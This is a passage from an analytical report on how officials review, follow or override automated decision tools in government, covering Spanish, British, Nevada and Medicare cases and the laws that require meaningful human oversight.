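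These deaths show that a low rating does not guarantee safety, but they do not show how well the system ranks danger. Most of the women killed could have low ratings simply because most women receive one. If 90% of assessed women were in the two lowest categories, the figures would mean that women with higher ratings were about seven times as likely to be killed. Even that comparison would be distorted, because women with higher ratings get more protection, which may have prevented some deaths. This resembles the selective labels problem in bail. Separating the accuracy of the ratings from the effect of protection would require detailed data on ratings, protection and later violence, but the government has not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and has refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

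Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) reports that the government has since made significant changes in response to scrutiny. The new version drops the lowest risk level, so every woman assessed should receive at least the measures for low risk. This gives more protection to women whose risk the software slightly underrates, even if no officer notices the error. It does less for a woman in extreme danger who is rated "low", because she still depends on an officer to raise her rating.

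### The effort of saying no to a British immigration tool

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which case an official should deal with next and what action to consider. It applies fixed rules to migrants' records and returns the results in order of priority. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training materials for the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials had to give an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. They also had more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with targets and a backlog will be tempted to accept recommendations without examining them.

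A small extension of the earlier cost rule shows how this could happen. Let q be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, C_F the harm of following a wrong one, C_O the harm of overriding a right one, and e the extra effort of rejecting it, measured in the same units. An official who counts that effort as a cost will reject the recommendation when

q > (C_O + e) / (C_O + C_F)

Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one each do 10 units of harm. If rejecting takes no extra effort, the official rejects any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If writing the explanation for a rejection feels like 2 units of harm, the official rejects only recommendations that are more than 60% likely to be wrong. For a tired official to whom it feels like 8 units, the threshold rises to 90%, so the official accepts some recommendations that are probably wrong.

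The size of this effect depends on the official and the task. Swedish caseworkers had to explain why they rejected job search assistance, yet they did so in 3,161 recorded cases. Supervisors in Allegheny County also had to give reasons, and still overrode many mandatory labels. Requiring a short explanation therefore does not always stop officials from overriding a recommendation. The explanations are also useful as data, and Rambjer's table of reasons depends on them. Requiring reasons for both accepting and overriding a recommendation would even out the effort, but hospital doctors who had to explain every override often picked a meaningless answer from the list.

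The Home Office disputes that its staff are under pressure to accept recommendations. In replies included in *Decision notice* (2024), from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, it says that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate actions and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. An official who accepts a recommendation still has to enter the action in the main casework system, so accepting and acting on it takes some effort too. The extra step may also give the official another chance to notice a mistake.

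The two sides also disagree about what the tool recommends. Privacy International reads the training materials to mean that the recommendations cover deportations, immigration bail conditions and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The Home Office says the tool only prioritises cases and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, or what bail conditions to set. The regulator accepted this and agreed that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. However, it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, and did not test how carefully officials review recommendations. It allowed the Home Office to withhold them.

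The priority a case receives can matter a great deal to the person concerned, even if an official makes every later decision. Privacy International points out that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Such an error could trigger a recommendation, and an official who looks only at the same record may be unable to notice it.

The Home Office checks its data and rules once a year using random samples. This might reveal a faulty rule, but it doesn't show whether officials were right to accept or reject particular recommendations. Neither the regulator's notice nor the campaigners' account gives an override rate. A useful test would be for a second official to review a random sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations, using the full file and without knowing the first official's choice.

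On 18 August 2025 Privacy International filed a broader complaint with the regulator. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' data by IPIC and by a second tool, used in reviews of electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that the 94-page submission also objects to "design nudges" towards accepting recommendations, and that the Home Office could be banned from using the tools unlawfully. No ruling appears to be public. According to Eastern Eye, the government maintains that the tool makes work more efficient and that an official reviews every recommendation.

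## Language models that draft decisions for officials to approve

The Home Office's immigration tool suggests an action to an official. The US state of Nevada has a language model write the entire ruling in unemployment appeals, which an official then signs or changes. The draft contains findings of fact, references to the law and a conclusion, so it can look as though someone has already weighed the evidence.

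### What there is to check in a draft

Unlike a risk score, a drafted ruling has no visible cut-off, and its wording may be just as firm in a close case as in a clear one. An agency can estimate the error rate by testing a sample of drafts, but an official reading a single draft doesn't see that rate.

A draft also makes many separate claims. Suppose a ruling contains 20 statements about the facts and the law, each 99% likely to be right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one ruling in five would contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes won't affect the outcome, but the official has to find a mistake to know whether it does.

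Other faults are not visible in the draft. An official can catch a wrong citation by looking up the law, but must open the case file to discover that the model ignored a document. When Nevada tested its tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong state law and did not gather information from all the documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Christopher Sewell, who runs the state's employment department, said that staff had fixed both problems.

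### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada began working with Google in September 2023 to deal with a backlog of unemployment appeals from the pandemic. TechRadar's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* reports that the state uses Google's Vertex AI Studio instead of training its own generative model. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the state holds hearings by video and feeds the transcript to the model, which compares it with relevant cases and with state and federal law. The model then recommends a decision to a referee, the official responsible for the appeal, who checks its findings and the law it relies on.

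Nevada officials said in 2024 that a written decision took three hours on average and that the model could produce one in five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The department now expects human review to add 10 to 30 minutes, which would bring the total to between 15 and 35 minutes. But the simplest decisions take only about 10 minutes by hand, so the referee would save no time on those.

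These savings depend on keeping the review short. An hour of speech produces a transcript of roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read, so a referee who spends 10 minutes on the review cannot read all of it. This matters less if the referee who signs the decision also held the hearing, because they heard the witnesses and may have formed a view before seeing the draft. A referee who knows the case only from the draft has little to compare it with.

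According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, a referee who agrees with a draft only has to sign it, while one who disagrees has to revise it and send it for further investigation. Because disagreeing takes more work, a busy referee may sign some drafts that seem more likely wrong than right.

Nevada's contract with Google requires a 90% success rate, as judged by state workers. That rate alone does not show whether the tool improves decisions, which also depends on how many wrong drafts referees correct and how often they make mistakes when writing rulings without it.

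Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, reported that the tool had cut the time to a decision by up to 75% and made decisions significantly more consistent. But in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks, so the 75% figure probably comes from trials or projections rather than ordinary casework.

According to an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the department has now rolled out the tool and claimants cannot opt out. Neither the department's award entry nor the newspaper's reporting gives a figure for how often referees change the drafts.

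A mistake the referee misses may be hard to undo. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. The article also warns that staff may feel pressure to approve drafts too quickly.

### Testing the reviewer as well as the tool

The tests that Sewell described measure how often the model is right, not how many wrong drafts a referee would catch. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the project's contract and security documents and considered Google's platform secure, but worried that reviewers could trust the drafts too much.

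Nevada could measure this by giving referees a mix of sound drafts and drafts with known errors, all for old appeals they had not worked on. Half of the referees could write down their own decision before opening the draft, to test whether forming a view first helps. A second trial could test a warning about likely errors in the same way.

Errors of judgement may be especially hard for a model to avoid and for a reviewer to notice. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tried to track whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans. They applied the language model Llama 3.1 and a tool that groups text by topic to case notes from a large Canadian child-protection agency. The tools could signal progress and departures from the plan, but they missed developments that take a social worker's judgement to recognise,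 which is where workers most wanted help.

Llama 3.1 is now an old model, and the study did not ask workers to review drafts. Still, the study gives a reason to test drafts on difficult cases separately. A model could reach a 90% average by doing well on routine appeals while failing on the few that depend on a witness's credibility.

### Medicare lets software approve but not refuse

Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring advance approval. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. For certain services, such as steroid injections for back pain, doctors there must request approval in advance or face a review before Medicare pays. One private company handles the requests in each state.

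The Medicare pilot might not involve language models. The *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, allows companies to use artificial intelligence, machine learning or "algorithmic decision logic". Each company runs its own proprietary algorithm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026).

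Software may approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Jeremy Friese, head of Humata Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, told Bloomberg Government that its computers could "under no circumstance ever" deny a request. This requires human review when an error could deprive a patient of care. If the software wrongly approves a request, Medicare may pay for an unnecessary treatment without any clinician reviewing the case.

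Clinicians who review only the requests that the software did not approve may take the lack of approval as a sign that something is wrong with a request. CMS's published rules do not require companies to prevent this by mixing in control cases, as DWP does.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and appeal when it refuses to pay.

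### Companies that earn money from refusals

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that Medicare pays its regular contractors based on what their reviews cost. WISeR companies instead receive a percentage of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. CMS reduces the savings by the share of claims that Medicare would have refused anyway.

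Suppose the average claim for a service is $1,000, the company's share is 10%, and Medicare previously refused 3% of these claims as medically unnecessary. The 10% is an invented figure. Before any adjustment for quality, the company would earn:

| What happens to the request | Company's payment |
|---|---|
| The company approves it | $0 |
| The company refuses it and the doctor gives up | $97 |
| The company refuses it three times within 120 days | $97, once |
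| The company refuses it, then approves a resubmission | $0 |
| The company refuses it, but the doctor treats the patient and wins an appeal | $0, after CMS takes back any payment |

A company earns the same $97 for a wrong refusal that nobody contests as for a correct one. CMS has some safeguards against this incentive. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency will audit decisions, lower payments for inaccurate ones and may remove companies that make too many errors. Companies must also pay for reviewing resubmissions.

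The financial penalty appears to be small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained about 1,000 pages of records about the pilot, described in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). According to EFF, a guide in these records shows that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. In the example, the company would still earn at least $87 for each uncontested refusal. The threat of removal may be a stronger deterrent, but only if audits find the errors.

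### How often reviewers changed the result

The closest figure to an override rate comes from Texas. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved initially, rising to 84% after a physician's review. This means that about 58% of the requests not approved initially (22 of every 38) were approved later.

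This could mean that the software approved 62% of requests and physicians then approved most of the rest, in which case they were clearly not rubber-stamping refusals. But if clinicians had already refused the other 38%, the company must have reversed many of its own decisions, perhaps because treating doctors sent better records. Either way, the figures don't show whether the remaining 16% of requests deserved refusal, and they cover only a short period in one state.

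Refusals elsewhere were more common. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". A high refusal rate might still be right for these services, because CMS chose them on suspicion of waste.

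CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about problems in the first three months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, staff said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed a rushed start.

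Doctors also provided less of the targeted care. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Patients in those states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

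Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped offering these treatments or requesting approval for them. Reviewing only refused requests would miss those doctors' patients. To judge the pilot, CMS would need to follow the health of everyone who might have received the treatments and have independent clinicians review samples of approvals and refusals.

CMS has more of the data than the public does. When Think Global Health asked the companies about refusal rates for its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, the ones in Oklahoma and Texas referred the questions to CMS. Democrats in Congress also pressed the agency for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

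The pilot's future is uncertain. In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching the pilot before the notice took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill containing it stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026. EFF is still obtaining records through its lawsuit.

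### When there are too few people to review

Agencies may not have enough staff to review everything their systems produce. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, a technology and security manager at the US Agriculture Department, who told a conference in October that a human in the loop is "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

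Rojas was talking about IT and security tools, not decisions on benefits. The proposal was also more limited than the quotation suggests. Software would run without a person only at an agency with strong risk management and well-protected networks, and it would have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Such limits can contain the damage from a faulty security tool, but they would do little to protect a claimant from losing benefits through a bad ruling, because a drafting tool needs no special access to write one.

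At the conference, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop and stressed that people remain responsible for the consequences of using AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. The National Institutes of Health is building controls on data and spending into the infrastructure that runs its AI tools. The State Department trains new foreign service officers in how to use such tools and when not to. None of these measures gives officials more time to check individual decisions.

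Reviewing 1,000 drafts for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours. If an agency has only 250 hours, it can spend 15 minutes on every draft, or 30 minutes on half of them and none on the rest. Reviewing half works well only if the agency can tell which drafts most need attention, and drafts do not come with a risk score. The agency could prioritize drafts by what is at stake for the claimant, or have a second system look for likely errors. That system would also need a threshold for flagging drafts, and it would miss some errors and flag some correct drafts.

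Requiring human sign-off does not guarantee that anyone has time to read the case. The opinion piece in The Nevada Independent cites lawsuits over private health insurers' use of automated tools, in which doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each refusal. In Ohio, by contrast, the WISeR contractor Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until it had a fully working system.

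## Laws that require a person to be able to override

European data protection law puts its strictest limits on decisions that software makes alone. An organisation can avoid those limits by giving a person the final say, even if that person spends only seconds on each case. Regulators and courts have had to work out how much the person must contribute to the decision. The EU's AI Act instead requires that people be able to override certain systems.

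### Decisions that software makes alone

The older approach began with a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A 1995 EU directive broadened the restriction. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

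Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal effect or affect the person to a similar degree. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's example of a similarly serious effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A government agency will usually need a law that authorises the decision. That law must give people at least the right to have a person intervene, to state their view and to challenge the outcome.

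Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its reach depends on what counts as human involvement. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities advised that this involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". The Dutch authority relied on the article in August 2026 when it fined Uber €825 million over software that suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority found no adequate human review, and that Uber planned to appeal. The article is harder to apply when a person makes the decision but nearly always follows a score.

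### Why the Court treated a credit score as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with a poor score.

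The Court treated the score itself, which software produced without anyone's involvement, as the decision, so it did not have to examine how carefully bank staff reviewed applications. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal site, observes that it is far from obvious that a score is a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders used it. The result therefore depends on how closely lenders follow the score. It matters less whether they approve it without checking or follow it because it is usually right, since Article 22 concerns what determined the outcome, whether or not that outcome was correct.

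The Court set no percentage for "almost all cases". Polish job-centre clerks, who changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, would seem to meet that standard, while Swedish caseworkers, who rejected over half of the recommendations for a programme, would not. But the Court was also worried about a gap between separate organisations, so it is less certain that its reasoning covers a score that an agency produces for its own officials.

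Rijo reports that a second ruling, in February 2025, requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and to take any claim of trade secrecy to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The ICO, the British regulator, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy. Organisations may now let software make significant decisions on its own, with extra conditions if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

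These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The new articles, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, do not define the phrase, but they require organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone). They also let a minister, with Parliament's approval, specify which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The articles do not require the minister to consider evidence about how well a type of review works.

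The ICO offered a fuller test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

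The reviewer has to do this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks, however thorough, are not enough, because the unchecked decisions are still made without human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement.

The draft also treats approving a benefit as a legal effect, just like refusing one. Under this reading, software that approved claims on its own would need the safeguards, whereas Medicare's pilot requires a clinician only for refusals. The guidance is not yet final, and *AdTech 3.0*, which the ICO published on 13 November 2026, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

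An official could meet all five of the ICO's criteria and still make the system's decisions worse, because the criteria cover only the conditions for a review. The EDPS standard is more demanding because it requires oversight to improve the decisions. An agency can check the ICO's criteria from job descriptions and training records, but it needs data on outcomes to check the EDPS standard.

The criterion that reviewers understand the system's outputs could also count against a sensible design. The officials who review requests for Universal Credit advances never see the fraud score, so their judgement is more independent than that of someone who sees it first, but they could hardly meet the criterion if it were read literally.

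After speaking to 30 employers, the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions in recruitment. Chambers, a legal publisher, says these employers did not realise this. According to the ICO, employers can either add meaningful human involvement, which moves a decision "out of scope" of the rules, or automate the decision and provide the safeguards.

If an agency adds a reviewer, the person affected loses the four specific safeguards and has to trust the review. Other duties still apply. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, notes that human review is part of complying with data protection law more generally.

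In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. It said reviewers should be informed and independent enough to form their own view, rather than one simply shaped by the system. In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need time and permission to act on that view.

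The committee recommends that the government introduce an AI Bill, create a new regulator and require prior approval for high-risk systems. These recommendations do not change the current test.

### What an official must find out before signing

British public bodies have a separate duty that applies even when an official signs the decision. It comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began, but teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the previous council's scheme.

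Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the same duty should apply to advice from AI. An authority that relies heavily on a system should investigate whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of each case.

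If a department treated a fraud flag as nearly conclusive without finding out how often such flags were wrong, that omission could, by Huq's argument, make a refusal unlawful even if an official had signed it. A department that used the flag only to choose which files to open would have less to prove.

However, the courts have made it hard for claimants to succeed. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the decision about what to investigate is mainly the authority's. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

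The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because a system's reliability becomes more central as an authority relies on it more. Either approach requires someone to bring a challenge, and Crick points out that people may not know AI influenced their case.

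### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively, even if an official makes every final decision.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do and notice when it malfunctions. They must stay aware of automation bias and be able to interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, choose not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it safely. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, adds that the person needs the competence, training and authority to do this.

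Article 14 is unusual for a law in naming automation bias, but the duty to be aware of it may achieve little. A developer can put a warning in the manual, but only a test can show whether the warning changes anyone's decisions. The power to override is more concrete, but most of the officials in the earlier cases, including the Polish clerks, already had it. Article 14 does most for officials who have no means of rejecting an output, and less for those who have the means but lack the time.

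The Act also exempts a listed system from the high-risk duties if it only does something like a narrow preparatory task and does not materially influence decisions. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so an agency that scores claimants should not be able to rely on it.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

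### Colorado puts the burden of proof on the employer

On 19 November 2026, Colorado's Attorney General adopted rules on when the law covers an automated tool that informs a human decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains how they work in hiring. If an employer looks at a candidate's score, rank or recommendation before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the outcome, contrary to what many organisations assume. The law then covers the tool unless the employer can prove otherwise.

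An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the necessary time, expertise and authority. In an example from the rules, a manager interviews every candidate and reviews their work samples, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with records of the review. A manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

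Employers may also cite a decision that went against the tool as evidence. This makes an override legally useful whether or not it was right, so a cautious employer might reject a few recommendations just to have the rejections on file. Even random overrides, like those of the official in the earlier example, would count as evidence.

If the law covers the tool, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. Candidates can also ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days without using AI. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

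Staney's account concerns employers choosing staff. It does not establish that the presumption applies to state agencies or counties when they recruit, let alone when they decide benefit claims or child-protection referrals. Some other states regulate public bodies, but much more lightly. According to the SSRC, an American social science organisation, Virginia passed a law in 2025 that requires some human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions. A bail judge would presumably meet that requirement just by making the decision, even if a recommendation had strongly influenced it. Kentucky's public-sector law requires human review depending on the risk or the use.

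### How human review can take a system out of stricter rules

US federal agencies follow a White House memo of April 2025, M-25-21, which sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. These include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for people to appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety.

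*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion piece by an employee of the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied this test. DHS decided that several tools the memo presumes to be high-impact were not, because its staff did not rely fully on their outputs. That standard makes it easier to exempt a tool than the memo's does, because an output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one.

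One of these tools is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. DHS says the tower "merely alerts". Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. An agent can recognise a false alarm on arrival, but by then the encounter has begun. As with the fraud model for benefit advances, people exercise judgement only after the software has selected the cases.

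Froude also argues that nobody can see an output and then act independently of it. That may be strictly true, but an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation only slightly more often when shown it. DHS could measure the influence of some of its tools in the same way, by withholding the output in a random share of cases.

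The effect of human review differs greatly between these laws.

| Rule | When the stricter duties apply | Effect of having a person decide |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision | Real review takes the decision outside the article, but token review does not |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Nobody is meaningfully involved in a significant decision | Meaningful involvement removes the four safeguards |
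| EU AI Act | The system has a listed high-risk use | Usually none, since oversight is itself one of the duties |
| Colorado's rules | The output materially influenced the decision | The employer has to prove that the review was independent |
| US memo M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for the decision | The agency can argue that the tool is not high-impact |

In Canada, it is hard to find out what the person overseeing a system does. The government published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, to make government more efficient. A tool that only officials use can still affect decisions about members of the public.

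The register includes each system's capabilities, data sources and developer. But Das and colleagues found that it obscures officials' discretion, the training they need and how they handle uncertainty. They argue that it presents AI as a set of reliable tools rather than as part of decisions that people might contest. They studied the register, not the systems themselves, so their results do not show that any agency has avoided its legal duties. The register also gives outsiders little help in checking whether an agency has correctly described a tool as merely advisory. Separately, a 2019 Canadian directive requires agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them.

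### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the mistaken assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's errors, when the research suggests they cannot. Green argues that such policies therefore make matters worse, because they legitimise flawed or controversial tools by offering false reassurance and let agencies and vendors blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong.

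The earlier cases give this argument considerable support. Most of the 62 bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and so did most Swedish caseworkers at identifying who needed help. But child-protection staff in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low, and in the Colorado trial children seem to have fared better when workers saw a score they were free to reject.

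Blame can also move from the person to the tool. In Kentucky, a recommendation to release someone appears to have protected judges from criticism, whereas Green expects the official to be blamed instead of the tool. The Joint Committee on Human Rights worries that blame may shift from the companies that develop AI to the organisations that use it. It wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which will seldom be an official who has a few minutes for each case.

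Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. It could not present human reviewers as a safeguard without showing that they catch errors. The public could then review the agency's case, and elected representatives or another democratic body would approve or reject it.

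One reply is that people are there to do more than catch errors. Crick cites Crootof and colleagues, who argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may also be there to justify a decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down or deal with those affected. A referee who finds few mistakes in the draft may still be worth having if they listen to the claimant. These other roles don't justify a policy that promises error correction, but they mean that an agency should specify the person's role before testing how well they perform it.

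Another response focuses less on the individual reviewer. According to Crick, Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) looks at the institution around the reviewer, including its competence, incentives and capacity. An agency might get better oversight from the same staff by giving them more time or having a second official check a sample of their work. Green's evidence test could cover these changes, since the agency would be testing the whole arrangement.

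The test would be hard to run well. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and an agency runs it on 1,000 old files with known answers, it would make only about 50 errors. If reviewers caught 25 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. The agency could plant more errors to narrow the range, but seeing errors so often may make reviewers more alert than they are in ordinary work.

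Test results from before a launch can also go out of date. In the western US county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the tool's apparent effects on screening faded over time. Sweden's employment service has replaced its algorithm and made overrides easier since 2022, so a test of the 2022 arrangement would not justify the current one.

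## When people follow, ignore or override: the cases compared

Override rates in the earlier cases range from under 1% among Polish job-centre clerks to 98.9% for allergy alerts at one American hospital. The cases also differ in how long people had to decide, what they had to do to override, and whether overriding helped.

| Case | Advice | Time to decide | What an override takes | Override rate | Did overrides help? |
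|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, Europe | Instruction | Seconds | Breaking a strict rule | 45% not fully followed; 10% no response or wrong direction | Probably not, but few cases |
| Air traffic conflict alerts, US | Alert | Short | Doing nothing | Higher where more alerts were false | No sign that controllers ignored true alerts |
| Hospital medication alerts | Alert | Seconds | A click or a reason; hard stops allow none | 49–96% in early studies, up to 98.9% since | Reviewers approved 53–82% |
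| Child protection, Allegheny County | Score, sometimes with a "mandatory" label | Enough to look up records | Supervisor's documented reasons, for the label | 21–34% of labels | Staff caught many scores that were too low |
| Child protection, Colorado trial | Score | A team discussion | Nothing | None, as there was no recommendation | Children may have fared better when teams saw the score |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Recommendation and scores | Minutes | A different decision | 18% | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
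| Job centres, Sweden | Recommendation | One remote meeting | Nothing, a reason or a committee's approval | 13.5% | 80% of caseworkers targeted need less well |
| Job centres, Poland | Profile | One interview | A change the rules made difficult | Under 1% | Unknown |
| Partner violence, Spain | Risk level | One set of questions | Raising the level | About 5% | Unknown |
| Immigration cases, UK | Suggested action | Varies | A written explanation | No public figure | Unknown |
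| Unemployment appeals, Nevada | Draft ruling | 10–30 minutes expected | Revision and further investigation | No public figure | Unknown |
| Medicare pilot, Texas | Approval or none | Up to three days | A clinician's review | 58% of requests not approved at first | Unknown |

These rates measure different things. The 45% for pilots includes crews who responded in the right direction but too weakly. Polish clerks could influence a profile by choosing a different answer beforehand, and nobody counted this as an override. The Texas figure may include companies reversing their own clinicians' refusals.

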